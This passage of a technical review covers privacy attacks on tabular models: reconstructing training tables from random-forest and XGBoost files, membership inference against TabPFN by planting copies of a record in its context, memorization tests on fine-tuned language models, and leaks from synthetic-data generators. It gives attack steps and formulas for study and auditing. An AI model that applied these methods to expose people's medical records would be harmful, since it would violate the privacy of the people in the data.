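| Adult | 750 | 12.5 points | 0.0 | 3.9 hours |
| Credit-card customers | 500 | 18.2 points | 0.0 | 1.7 hours |

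The gap attack would have an AUC of 0.53 against the COMPAS forest, yet the whole training table was recovered from its model file. The counts in the file show how many people in the table took each path through a tree, even if the forest predicts no better for those people than for others. A small generalisation gap therefore doesn't mean that a hospital can safely share its model file.

Ferry and colleagues tested samples of up to 1,500. On Adult and the credit-card data they had to stop earlier, because the solver's Python interface couldn't handle larger problems. Solving time grew roughly as N^1.4 to N^2.4, depending on the dataset, where N is the sample size. If those trends continued, a table of 10,000 patients like the hospital's would take between two days and three months. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the tested sizes and applies only without bootstrap sampling. With bootstrap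 sampling, the solver sometimes had difficulty even with 100 people. On the credit-card data, four out of five runs on a forest of 100 full-depth trees found no table that fitted the forest within the five-hour limit.

The attack can't recover exact numbers either. If the forest splits age only at 60 and 75, the attacker learns that Ruth is over 75 but not that she is 91. The attack also depends on the counts, and Ferry and colleagues left forests without them to future work. An attacker without the file may be able to copy a tree by querying it, according to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026). But a confidence score of 0.75 doesn't show whether a leaf holds four patients or 400.

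Releasing several models trained on the same people's records makes reconstruction easier. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) tests Ferry and colleagues' attack on up to 200 trees that predicted almost equally well, all trained on the same 100 records. The reconstruction error was lower when the released trees differed more from one another.

### Forests trained with differential privacy

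Gorgé and colleagues attacked forests with splits chosen at random, independently of the data, and random noise added to each count. Each tree uses all the records, so the trees must share the privacy budget, ε. With 10 trees and an ε of 5, the noise changes a count by about two people on average, which is a lot when a tree spreads 100 people over 32 leaves, or about three per leaf.

The solver now has to estimate the true counts as well as the training data. It searches for the combination that makes the noise most probable, given how the forest adds it. The table below shows the reconstruction error for forests of 10 trees with a depth of 5, trained on 100 people. A lower ε means stronger privacy.

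| ε | Adult | COMPAS | Credit-card customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| 30 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Random guessing | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

The attack did worse than random guessing only at an ε of 0.1, and forests with that much noise often predicted no better than always guessing the most common label. Most forests that resisted the attack also predicted no better than that. The few that still predicted usefully had either a single tree or 20 to 30 trees.

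Each additional tree gives the attacker more information but also adds noise to all the counts. On COMPAS, with an ε of 5 and a depth of 5, the error was 0.18 with one tree, 0.07 with 10 and 0.25 with 30.

Gorgé and colleagues conclude that forests with meaningful privacy guarantees can still leak substantial portions of their training data. This is not surprising at an ε of 5 or more, because such a guarantee is weak. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an ε of 1 limits any membership attack to a true positive rate of 0.27%, while an ε of 5 allows 15% and an ε of 10 allows nearly 100%.

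The results at an ε of 1 are harder to interpret. The attack beat random guessing, but some of that improvement could come from general patterns, as with attribute inference. Comparing the reconstructed table with a fresh sample of 100 people from the same population would show how much came from the training records.

The loss of accuracy may also be less severe in larger tables, where the same noise matters less. In *Lumberjack*, Lebeda, Erb and colleagues (2026) trained differentially private forests on Adult and on four census tables of 138,554 to 378,817 people. Their method removes branches that contain too few people. At moderate privacy levels, it often predicted better than a single decision tree trained without privacy protection, though not as well as an unprotected forest. They measured accuracy but didn't test how well these forests resist reconstruction. They also found privacy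 errors in more than ten earlier papers on such forests, so a forest's stated ε may not be reliable.

### Boosted trees

Boosted trees can reveal the same counts less directly. *TimberStrike* (Di Gennaro, De Lucia et al., 2025) showed how to calculate them from other numbers that XGBoost uses in training. Each leaf has a total, H, which is the sum of p(1 − p) over the training records in that leaf, where p is the model's current prediction for each record. Before the first tree, p is the same for every record. If p is 0.5, each record adds 0.25 to H, so a leaf with an H of 3 must contain 12 records.

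The leaf's output value, v, then reveals the labels. If η is the learning rate and λ is a setting that limits extreme outputs, the attacker calculates

G = −v(H + λ)/η

and the number of records with a positive label is 12p − G. With v = 0.15, η = 0.3 and λ = 1, G is −2, so eight of the 12 patients were readmitted. For later trees, a solver assigns the records to leaves so that the totals match as closely as possible, which narrows the range of each feature.

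Di Gennaro and colleagues tested the attack on federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. The attacker was one of the participants. In one of the five systems, participants train complete models on their own data and send them to one another, much as the hospital sends its file to a partner.

On a stroke-prediction table covering 5,110 people, the attack recovered 73–87% of values, depending on the system and the depth of the trees. On a smaller diabetes table with only numerical features, it recovered 54–73%. A numerical estimate counted as correct if it was within about a third of a standard deviation of the true value, or just under four years for age in the diabetes table.

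Di Gennaro and colleagues say they reconstructed 73% to 96% of the stroke dataset, with the top figure coming from the five most important features. These are percentages of individual values, not of people whose whole record was recovered. Many people's values for a feature such as heart disease are also easy to guess. Because strokes were rare in the table, the researchers added artificial stroke cases before training, so some of the recovered rows may not describe real people.

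Differential privacy again greatly reduced accuracy. On the diabetes table, enough noise to reduce the share of recovered values from 73% to 54% also lowered the model's AUC for predicting diabetes from 0.81 to about 0.6.

### What a recovered table reveals about Ruth

Someone with an exact copy of the table could answer both inference questions. A membership attacker could look for Ruth's row, and the neighbour could find the row with her age group, postcode and sex and read her HIV status. Neither would need shadow models or records of similar patients. The answer would also come from Ruth's own record, whereas the white-box neuron attack relied mostly on general patterns.

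The recovered table has no names, so the attacker still has to recognise Ruth's row. This is easier for a single-out than for someone whose row looks like other people's. The COMPAS forest in the scaling test misclassified about 30% of its training records. A full-depth tree trained on every record can misclassify one only when people with identical features have different labels, so many people in that sample must have shared all their features with someone else. A row that matches one of them might therefore be someone else's.

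Errors in the copy affect the two attacks differently. A membership attacker may be unable to tell a slightly wrong version of Ruth's row from a correct version of someone else's. The neighbour needs only one value to be correct and already knows most of the others. Ferry and colleagues found that the more columns the attacker knew for everyone in the table, the fewer errors the solver made in the remaining columns. But knowing some people's complete rows barely helped it recover other people's. If no tree splits on HIV status, the counts can't reveal it directly, however many trees there are.

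An attacker interested only in Ruth may not need the whole table. They could add a condition to the puzzle, such as her row being missing or her status being "negative", and use the solver to check whether any table still fits. If the counts are exact and the solver proves that no table fits, the condition must be false, which is a certainty that LiRA never provides. If tables with "positive" and tables with "negative" fit equally well, the attacker can't determine her status from the file.

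## Do newer kinds of tabular model leak too?

A saved random forest can contain enough information to reconstruct its training table. Some newer models use the table even more directly, as an input to every prediction.

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL are neural networks trained once, on millions of simulated tables. To predict readmissions, the hospital would give the network a new patient's features along with its past patients' records, including their outcomes. These past records are called the context. The network compares the new patient with the context and returns a probability for each label, without changing its weights.

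The simulated tables contain no real people, so Ruth can't have been in the training data. For these models, a member is someone whose row is in the context, so Ruth is at risk if hers is there. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, point out that the context rows, or a non-private representation of them, must be available whenever the model makes a prediction. A partner who received everything needed to run the hospital's model would therefore also receive the patients' records or something derived from them. Someone who can't see the context, such as a user of the hospital's web page, would need an attack to learn about the patients in it.

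### How one row changes a prediction

The network's real calculation is complicated, but a weighted vote shows roughly why an attacker can detect a row in the context. Suppose each context row votes for its own label, and rows more similar to the patient being scored count for more. Four patients are somewhat like Ruth, and each gets half a vote. One of them was readmitted, so the confidence that Ruth will be readmitted is 0.5/2, or 0.25. If Ruth's own row, labeled as readmitted, is in the context, it matches perfectly and gets a full vote, which raises the confidence to 1.5/3, or 0.50. For a readmitted 34-year-old with 40 close matches, 12 of whom were also readmitted, including the patient's own row would raise the confidence only from 12/40 to 13/41, or from 0.30 to 0.32.

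An attacker can look for such differences with LiRA, using shadow contexts in place of shadow models. The attacks in *TabPATE* use 128 shadow contexts, half with the target's row and half without. This takes much less computation than training 128 models, because the attacker only has to swap some rows and query the network again. An attacker with a copy of the same pretrained network also doesn't have to guess what type of model the hospital used.

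### Four attackers against TabPFN

*TabPATE* compares attackers by whether they see probabilities or only labels, and by whether they can add rows to the context. The results are averages over five tables.

| Attack | Attacker sees | Can add rows | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the record | labels | no | 0.55 | 1.4% |
| LiRA | probabilities | no | 0.73 | 9.9% |
| Counting planted copies | labels | yes | 0.81 | 29.7% |
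| LiRA with planted copies | probabilities | yes | 0.96 | 75.4% |

The first attack barely beats guessing, and changing the amount of noise or the number of altered copies made little difference.

An attacker who can add rows to the context plants copies of Ruth's record with the wrong label, "not readmitted". If the page shows only labels, the attacker counts how many copies it takes to change the prediction. More are needed if her real row is in the context, because that row supports the correct label. If the page shows probabilities, the attacker plants 20 copies and runs LiRA on the result. The planted rows match Ruth exactly, so they probably outweigh the other patients' rows. The prediction then depends mainly on whether her real row, with the correct label, is also in the context.

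All four attackers need Ruth's features and enough similar records to build the shadow contexts, and LiRA also needs her true label. These are the usual requirements for a strong membership attack. Adding rows to the hospital's table is a much bigger requirement. A clinic that contributes records could do it, but an ordinary user of the web page could not. The hospital might notice 20 identical patient records.

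The averages hide large differences between the tables.

| Table | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR at 1% FPR | With 20 planted copies: AUC | With 20 planted copies: TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit applicants | 0.66 | 4.7% | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Blood donors | 0.60 | 1.1% | 0.83 | 15.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.68 | 6.6% | 1.00 | 98.2% |
| Vehicle | 0.98 | 64.3% | 1.00 | 96.8% |
| KC1 | 0.75 | 10.0% | 0.96 | 67.0% |

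The rates for LiRA without planted copies average 17.3% in this breakdown, well above the 9.9% in the main results. Without Vehicle, the average falls to 5.6%. Vehicle contains measurements of vehicle silhouettes, and KC1 describes pieces of software. On the three tables about people, LiRA identified about 4% of members at an FPR of 1%. That is four times the rate from guessing, but not nearly enough to find Ruth reliably.

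The blood donors may have been safer because their table has only four features, which allows fewer unusual combinations. Tables with more features tended to leak more. But the credit table, with 20 features, leaked slightly less than the diabetes table, with eight, so the number of features only partly explains the leakage.

Simpler attacks would have missed most of this leakage. A loss threshold averaged an AUC of 0.55 and the gap attack 0.53. The latter implies that TabPFN was only about seven percentage points more accurate on records in the context than on others, so a hospital that checked only this gap would see little reason to worry.

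Larger tables leaked less, but not always by much. On a table of 38,474 electricity records, LiRA had an AUC of 0.71 and found 10.4% of members at an FPR of 1%. On Adult, which has 48,842 people, its AUC was 0.576 and it found 3.8% of members at the same FPR. If an attacker thought a person had a 10% chance of being in the Adult table, a flag from LiRA at that FPR would raise the chance to about 30%, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary classifiers that Pêra and colleagues tested. Part of the difference may come from how well each team's attack worked.

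### The most exposed patients

Alrawajfeh and colleagues looked at individual records, using 1,014 from a maternal health study, each with six features. They drew 4,000 contexts of 507 rows, so that each record was in 2,000 contexts and absent from the other 2,000. For each context, they measured the model's confidence in every record's true label. They calculated an AUC for each record, as Knolle and colleagues had done for medical models.

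| | TabPFN v3 | TabICL v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean AUC per record | 0.686 | 0.708 |
| AUC reached by the most exposed 5% | 0.864 | 0.977 |
| Attack accuracy for the single most exposed record | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The last row is the most striking, but it describes one record out of 1,014, and its value is an estimate from normal curves fitted to that record's scores rather than a count of correct guesses.

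The middle row better shows how many patients are in danger. If the curves for members and non-members are equally wide, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm would recognise a record with an AUC of 0.977 about 69% of the time. The rate falls to 22% for an AUC of 0.864 and 5% for 0.686. With TabICL, an attack would therefore usually succeed on roughly 50 of the 1,014 records, while most of the others were much harder to identify.

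These tests assume a well-informed attacker. The researchers drew the contexts from all 1,014 records and their labels, so the attacker effectively knows everyone who could be in the table, but not which of them are. Contexts drawn from such a small pool also overlap a lot, which makes the scores vary less than they would with contexts from a large population. Alrawajfeh and colleagues corrected for this by widening the curves by a factor of √2. Without the correction, the AUC would have been about 0.998 instead of 0.977. The true risk from an outsider with a few hundred records from another hospital could still be lower.

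Both papers tested only membership inference and proposed defences based on differential privacy. Attribute inference might work too. If the neighbour tried both values of Ruth's HIV status, only the correct one would produce an exact match with a row in the context. A network that responds strongly to exact matches should then be more confident about her true outcome with the correct value. But changing one value among many may make too little difference to detect, as Zhao and colleagues found for ordinary classifiers.

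### What stays in the weights

Some developers now train tabular foundation models on real tables as well as simulated ones. A company could also fine-tune a model (train it further) on its own records, then let customers use it with their own context rows. The company's records could then leak only through the network's weights.

*Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (Capano and Böhler, 2026) tested this on ConTextTab, a tabular foundation model trained on real tables. The model normally predicts from the context, which makes it hard to tell whether it has also memorised anything. The paper's method, ICLMEM, gives the model a context that doesn't help it predict. For a readmission model, it would work like this.

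1. Make one copy of Ruth's row for each possible label, so that one says "readmitted" and the other says "not readmitted".
2. Use these copies as the context and ask the model for Ruth's label. The context supports both answers equally, so any preference must come from the weights.
3. Repeat this with 48 versions of the context, some with extra columns or more copies of one label, and average the loss.
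4. Subtract the average loss of the original model, before fine-tuning. This allows for labels that are easy to guess from the features.

A low result suggests that the model saw Ruth's row during fine-tuning.

To encourage memorisation, Capano and Böhler fine-tuned the model on one table at a time and showed it the same rows in the same groups for up to 500 epochs, or passes through the data. The tasks included predicting the prices of baby products and motorbikes and the ratings of beer and chocolate. They detected memorisation in eight of the ten tasks, with AUCs of up to 0.67.

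The standard for detection was low, because any corrected AUC above 0.5 could qualify. In many runs the model predicted labels for only 50 rows at a time, and the published rates suggest that these 50 rows were the members in the test. With so few members, chance can easily shift an AUC by 0.05, and the figure given for each task is the highest from many runs. The runs with 512 rows, including the one that produced the AUC of 0.67 on baby products, are more convincing.

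The most worrying result for individual records came from the beer ratings, where the researchers had scrambled some members' labels so that the model could learn them only by memorizing them. The attack found 17% of those members at an FPR of 1%. With the real labels and the same training settings, the AUC was 0.497, which is no better than guessing.

Memorisation largely disappeared when the model was trained more realistically. The attack had detected it in five tasks when training used 512 rows at a time, but detected it in only two when the model trained on all ten tables together. When each training step also used a fresh random sample of rows, the attack detected memorisation only in the motorbike task, with an AUC of 0.575 after ten epochs. It detected none within the two to five epochs that developers usually train for.

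These results don't conflict with the attacks on TabPFN, because they concern people whose records were used for fine-tuning. Those people may be fairly safe even though people whose records are in the context are exposed. The results also cover only one model, and the attack didn't use shadow models, which would have taken too much computing power for a model of this size. A stronger attack might have found more leakage.

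### Language models trained on tables

An organisation can also write its table out as text and give it to a language model. *TabPATE* includes a small test of this, with the German credit data placed in the context windows of two language models. The attack that counts planted copies had AUCs of 0.73 and 0.74 against these models, compared with 0.88 against TabPFN.

Fine-tuning a language model on tables can leave a much clearer trace of them in its weights than Capano and Böhler found in ConTextTab. In *Tab-MIA*, German, Antebi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (two versions of Llama, plus Mistral and Gemma) for one to three epochs. They trained on half the tables and kept the rest as non-members.

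Min-K%++ was the most successful attack in most tests. A language model assigns a probability to each small piece of text. The attack adjusts these probabilities for how predictable the text is at each point, then uses only the lowest 20% of the resulting scores. Text that wasn't in the training data usually contains some values the model finds hard to predict, so if even the lowest scores are fairly high, the model was probably trained on that text. The attack requires access to the probabilities but no shadow models.

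The table gives the lowest and highest AUCs across the four models.

| Data | One epoch | Two epochs | Three epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.54–0.55 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.64–0.72 |
| California housing | 0.54–0.59 | 0.63–0.73 | 0.74–0.88 |
| Wikipedia tables (WTQ) | 0.58–0.70 | 0.75–0.88 | 0.90–0.98 |

The risk rose quickly with each pass through the data, and the two larger models usually leaked more than the two smaller ones. German and colleagues conclude that three epochs make models highly vulnerable, with AUCs approaching 0.90 in most cases. That is true of the Wikipedia tables, but Adult, the only one of their five collections in which each row describes a private individual, leaked least.

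The results for Adult also exaggerate the risk to any one person in it. The researchers split the table into blocks of 20 rows, and the attack had to decide whether the model had trained on a whole block, which provides much more evidence than a single row. If each row contributed equally and independently, an AUC of 0.715 for a block would correspond to only about 0.55 for one person. This is a rough calculation, since the attack doesn't simply add up the evidence from each row, but an attacker interested in Ruth would probably do much worse than the published figures.

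Leakage also depends on how the organisation writes out the table. German and colleagues compared six formats. Ruth's row could appear as plain values separated by commas ("91,N4,F,positive,yes"), as pairs ("Age: 91 | Postcode: N4"), as short sentences ("Age is 91. Postcode is N4."), or in Markdown, HTML or JSON, which surround the values with extra symbols. The comma-separated and paired formats usually leaked most. On the California housing data, the best attack on Mistral had an AUC of 0.93 with pairs but only 0.61 with JSON. German and colleagues suggest that the extra symbols in HTML and JSON draw the model's attention away from the values.

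An attack can work without knowledge of the format, though it is generally less accurate. In a test on Gemma, the AUC was between 0.82 and 0.87 when the attacker used the same format as the model's owner, and between 0.62 and 0.82 when the attacker used a different one.

German and colleagues also tested the models before fine-tuning, to see whether they had already memorised the Wikipedia tables. The AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.72. This is weaker evidence because the members were real tables and the non-members were imitations written by another language model, so the attack may have detected that difference. Capano and Böhler list this kind of mismatch among the common mistakes in membership tests.

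### Synthetic tables

Instead of giving anyone access to a model, the hospital could publish a table of artificial patients. A generator, which is itself a model, learns the patterns in the real table and produces new rows that follow them. It can leak information about the real records, although organisations often see synthetic data as safe because no row is meant to describe a real person. Guépin and colleagues had already shown that an attacker can identify some of the people whose records Synthpop, an older generator, was trained on.

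*On Privacy in Data-Space Tabular Diffusion Models* (Zamanlooy, Bassak and colleagues, 2026) studies ClavaDDPM and TabDiff, two diffusion models that are among the best current generators. During training, the developer adds random noise to real rows, and the network learns to predict the noise so that it can remove it. To create an artificial patient, the network starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until a plausible row remains.

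The researchers trained the generators on two tables. One has more than a million transactions from a Czech bank, with eight columns. The other has just over 100,000 records of diabetes patients from 130 US hospitals, with 47 features. Their main attack won a competition for attacks on these models. It works because a network is usually better at removing noise from rows it trained on.

1. Train shadow generators on similar data.
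2. Add noise to a record, ask a shadow generator to predict the noise, and measure the error. Repeat this with many different amounts of noise.
3. Train a classifier to distinguish the errors on members from the errors on non-members.
4. Measure the target generator's errors on Ruth's record and give them to the classifier.

The last step requires the generator's file. An attacker who has only the published synthetic table instead trains a new generator on that table and measures the new generator's errors.

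Zamanlooy and colleagues measured success by the TPR at an FPR of 10%. That FPR is too high to show whether an attacker could identify anyone with confidence, but the measure does show whether a change increases or reduces the leak. Attacks on both generators succeeded more often when the developer trained for longer or used a larger network, and much less often when the training table was larger. Publishing more synthetic rows also helped the attacker, especially for ClavaDDPM when the training table was small and the owner released ten times as many synthetic rows as there were real ones.

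In the standard version of the test, the attacker knows how the owner trained the generator and has real data from the same source. The attacks still worked when the attacker knew less about the training, had imperfect data or had less computing power.

Other attacks need only the synthetic table and some similar real records. One of them, DOMIAS, compares a record's estimated probability under the synthetic data with its estimated probability in the real population. The runner-up in the competition combined DOMIAS with RMIA and several distance measures.

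### Why distance measures miss the leak

Publishers of synthetic data often check its privacy by measuring how close the synthetic rows are to real ones. A common measure, distance to closest record, compares the training table with a set of real rows held out from training. It calculates the share of synthetic rows whose nearest real neighbour is in the training table. If the two sets are the same size, the ideal share is 50%. A generator that copies its training rows would score much higher.

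For ClavaDDPM, this measure mostly moved in the right direction when Zamanlooy and colleagues changed the length of training or the size of the table, though it understated how much an attacker with the model file gained from longer training. When they changed the size of the network, it reflected the risk on the diabetes data but not on the bank data. For TabDiff, it stayed close to the ideal value in almost every test, even when the attacks found substantial leaks.

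The researchers suggest that the bank table has so many rows and so few columns that ClavaDDPM doesn't produce obvious near-copies, although it still leaks. A generator can also predict noise unusually well for Ruth's record without producing a row that looks like hers. An attacker with the generator's file can detect this, even though a measure based only on generated rows would miss it.

Averaging can also hide the leak of a single record. Suppose the hospital publishes 10,000 synthetic patients, and five of them closely resemble Ruth because the generator memorised her record. If the other 9,995 are evenly divided between the two sets of real rows, the measure comes to 50.025%. Random variation would typically move it by about half a percentage point in either direction, so the hospital would see nothing wrong. An attacker looking for Ruth would ignore the other 9,995 rows. If shadow generators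 trained without her almost never produced a 91-year-old woman from N4 with HIV, finding five would be strong evidence that her record was in the table.

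## Is the risk underestimated or overstated?

Most of the attacks described so far were tested under conditions that favoured the attacker: good data, plenty of computing power, and usually a test in which half the people were members. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer argue that these attacks are only a weak threat under realistic conditions. They think organisations that use the attacks as their main measure of privacy will give up accuracy for protection they don't need, and they suggest that regulators could relax the rules for predictive models.

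### Five conditions for a real threat

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer count an attack as a real threat only if it meets five conditions at once.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sensitive disclosure | The training data covers a whole population, everyone who matches what the attacker knows has the same confidential value, and the attacker could plausibly know that much |
| No overfitting | The generalisation gap is at most 10 percentage points |
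| Competitive model | Test accuracy is within 5% of the best published result |
| Reliable answers | The FPR is close to zero, and at least 95% of the people flagged are members when 10% of the candidates are |
| Reasonable cost | The attacker trains no more than one extra model and needs neither a complex scoring method nor a very large number of queries |

The middle three conditions are there because nobody would deploy a badly overfitted or inaccurate model, and because an attacker who is often wrong can't prove anything about a particular person. The cost condition follows European data protection law, which considers the means someone is reasonably likely to use.

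The researchers applied the last four conditions to 13 influential black-box attacks, which gave 61 pairs of attack and dataset. They could calculate the generalisation gap for 37 pairs, 27 of which used overfitted models. Only 12 of the 50 pairs with a known test accuracy used competitive models. The attack was reliable in 16 of the 61 pairs, although about ten others lacked the figures needed to judge. Eight of the 13 attacks needed a lot of computation.

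No attack met all four conditions. One attack on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, failed only one of them, because it needed 50 extra models, but it identified just one member.

Part of the overfitting in these tests comes from how researchers split the data. They often train the target model on a small part of it and keep as much as half for shadow models. A company would normally train on all its data, which would reduce the overfitting.

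The count of 16 understates how reliable current attacks are, because many of the 13 attacks are old. LiRA and RMIA were reliable in nine of their ten pairs. However, researchers usually choose the threshold using the target model's own training data, which makes perfect precision easier for them to reach than for an outsider.

### What a flag is worth

The reliability condition depends on precision, the share of flagged people who really are members. Suppose an attacker tests N people and a share p of them are members. The attack flags N × p × TPR members and N × (1 − p) × FPR non-members. Dividing the first number by the total flagged gives

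precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

The 2016 shadow-model attack had a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 3.06% against one image classifier. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 candidates are members, the attack flags 495 members and about 15 non-members, a precision of 97%. If only 100 are members, it flags 99 members and about 28 non-members, and precision falls to 78% because there are more non-members to flag by mistake.

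The formula is simpler in odds, because a flag multiplies the attacker's prior odds that someone is a member by TPR/FPR, which is about 32 here. The likelihood ratio of 9.3 in the earlier LiRA attack on Ruth multiplies the odds in the same way. If the prior is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, the odds become 9.3 to 9. Her probability of membership is then 51%, compared with 90% when the prior odds were even.

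The table shows how likely membership is after each result, for different priors. The last two columns use LiRA's published results at an FPR of 0.1%.

| Prior | Ruth's ratio of 9.3 | 2016 attack | LiRA, Purchase-100 | LiRA, Texas-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 25% | 29% | 77% |
| 10% | 51% | 78% | 82% | 97% |
| 50% | 90% | 97% | 98% | 99.7% |
| 80% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 99.9% |

If a record has a 10% prior probability of being a member, a flag must multiply the odds of membership by 171 to raise that probability to 95%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack must correctly flag at least 17.1% of members to achieve this. LiRA did so on the Texas-100 hospital table but not on the Purchase-100 shopping table.

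### LiRA with fewer advantages

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer also cite the study of LiRA that Jebreel and Sánchez wrote with Mona Khalil, so the two papers aren't independent. The LiRA study used models trained in ways that limit overfitting, thresholds set without the target's training data, and priors of 10% and 1%.

The table gives its results for neural networks trained on Purchase-100. To limit overfitting, the researchers randomly switched off half the neurons at each training step and increased the penalty on large weights. The thresholds in the last three rows come from shadow models, with a target FPR of 0.001%.

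| | Standard training | Training that limits overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training records | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| Accuracy on new records | 94.9% | 93.2% |
| Members found at an FPR of 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Members found at the target FPR | 0.516% | 0.019% |
| Precision with a 10% prior | 98.8% | 81.1% |
| Precision with a 1% prior | 89.9% | 57.7% |

Each model was trained on about 98,700 shoppers. At the strict threshold, LiRA identified about 510 of them under standard training and about 19 after the changes. Its precision also became much more variable, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points at the 10% prior. This is good evidence that careful training can remove most of what LiRA detects.

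However, the standard model nearly passes the tests in *A Critical Review*. Its gap is 4.8 points, its test accuracy is above the 90% that the paper lists as the best published result, and LiRA's precision is 98.8% at a 10% prior. Only the need to train 256 shadow models counts against the attack. The safer model was 1.7 points less accurate on new records, so a company that cared only about accuracy would have chosen the standard model, which leaks more.

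A model can also stay within a limit on the accuracy gap and still leak membership information. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the standard model had a gap of only 6.3 points, but its average loss was 71 times higher on new images than on training images. The LiRA attack identified 10.3% of the model's training images at an FPR of 0.1%.

Jebreel and Sánchez then repeated the whole attack 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. It flagged 4,833 images in at least one run but only 367 in all 12. They conclude that a single run can't reliably identify a small set of vulnerable records.

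Requiring all 12 runs to agree is a strict test. The reported figures imply that an average run flagged about 1,550 images, of which roughly a quarter were flagged in all 12. Rankings of images by vulnerability were more consistent, with any two runs sharing about two thirds of their top 1%.

This instability matters less to an outsider than precision does. If the hospital's released model has memorised Ruth's record, it doesn't help her that another training run might have memorised somebody else's.

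### The exhaustive-data paradox

The argument for the sensitive-disclosure condition is about the training data and applies to any membership attack, however good. Domingo-Ferrer gives the example of Alice, who wants to know whether her neighbour Neil was in a training table. If the table is only a sample of the population, the record she detects may belong to someone else who matches what she knows about Neil, so he can plausibly deny being in it. If the table covers the whole population, he must be in it, and Alice learns nothing from the attack. She could still learn his income, but only if everyone in the table who matches what she knows about him has a similar income.

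A smaller sample makes it easier to deny that a matching record belongs to a particular person, because a record that is unique in a small sample is less likely to be unique in the population. That doubt protects Ruth, a 91-year-old woman in N4, against someone who knows only her age, sex and postcode, as long as other women of her age live there.

The argument that a match could be someone else is weaker when the attacker knows more about the person. The usual membership test gives the attacker the full record, and Rocher and colleagues estimated that 15 demographic attributes are enough to identify almost any American. If no one else has the same values in every column, the person can't claim the match is someone else.

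The other half of the paradox depends on everyone knowing who belongs to the population, as they do with a national census. Outsiders don't know who an HIV clinic's patients are. If the clinic trained a model on all its patients' records, finding out that someone was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis, and the complete coverage would make their membership harder to deny.

The paradox also has a problem as a test. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer say that an attribute can be disclosed with certainty only if the data is exhaustive, but that membership is already known in that case. By that standard, no attack could both reveal unknown membership and disclose an attribute with certainty, so failing the test doesn't show how well a particular attack works.

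### Near-copies and mistaken identity

Experiments with near-copies give better support for deniability. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested news articles that were not in a language model's training data, although slightly different versions of them were. They set LiRA's threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% when the training data contained no similar article. With the near-copies present, LiRA wrongly flagged 99.7% of the absent articles as training data.

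They also trained image classifiers with eight altered copies of each target image, which made it much harder to tell whether the original was in the training data too. For the most vulnerable images, the attack's AUC fell from roughly 0.78 to 0.56.

Liu and colleagues used text and images, but hospital tables contain near-copies too. If two patients have almost identical rows, an attacker may detect one patient's row and attribute it to the other. If the near-copies are Ruth's own earlier stays, an attacker who flags the wrong row still learns that she was a patient. According to *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, training on a patient's past records can shift a model's predictions on that patient's future records. An attacker might therefore learn something about Ruth from a record created after the hospital trained its model.

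### Cost and coverage

*Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies retraining as the main obstacle to using attacks like LiRA for routine, large-scale audits. This objection is reasonable for large image or language models, but much weaker for models trained on small tables. If a boosted-tree model takes five seconds to train on the hospital's 10,000 rows, training 256 of them takes about 21 minutes on one computer.

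Preen and Smith also describe LiRA as computationally demanding for people who assess models, though their experiments on trees used more than 70 million shadow models.

The cost condition depends only on the number of models, so an attack that uses two shadow logistic regressions is "high-cost" even if they train in under a second. A tabular foundation model doesn't need retraining, and the attacks in *TabPATE* only swap the rows in its context. Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer are right to stress that similar patient records are harder to get, because shadow models trained on unsuitable records can produce many false positives.

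Their review also covers only attacks on neural networks, which leaves out the trees and in-context models that organisations often use on tables. In *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios*, Niu, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested their attack, PL-MIA, on boosted trees using Purchase-100. PL-MIA calculates LiRA's likelihood ratio for the target and compares it with other people's ratios, as RMIA does with its own scores. RMIA only counts how many people the target scores higher than, while PL-MIA also uses the size of each difference.

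The table shows the share of members each attack found at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Depth limit | PL-MIA | RMIA | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.2% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 19.7% | 3.9% |
| 7 | 31.3% | 23.1% | 3.8% |

At a 10% prior, PL-MIA's precision would be about 98.6% against the shallowest trees and 99.7% against the deepest, both above the 95% standard. The attack's AUC was at least 0.94 at every depth, so these models exposed ordinary records as well as unusual ones.

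These results are probably more extreme than a hospital would see from a model with only two labels. Purchase-100 has 100 labels, which makes models trained on it leak an unusual amount of information, and such high AUCs suggest that the trees fitted their training records very closely. But the results show that conclusions about neural networks don't automatically apply to trees.

### Harm without certainty

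Suppose an insurer wants to avoid people with HIV. It has 1,000 applicants, 100 of whom are in the HIV clinic's table, and runs an attack with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 3.06%. If it rejects everyone the attack flags, it turns away 99 of the clinic's patients and about 28 people who were never treated there. The attack's precision is only 78%, too low to meet the reliability condition, but it would still harm about 127 people. Each could plausibly deny being a patient, but only if the insurer told them why it rejected them.

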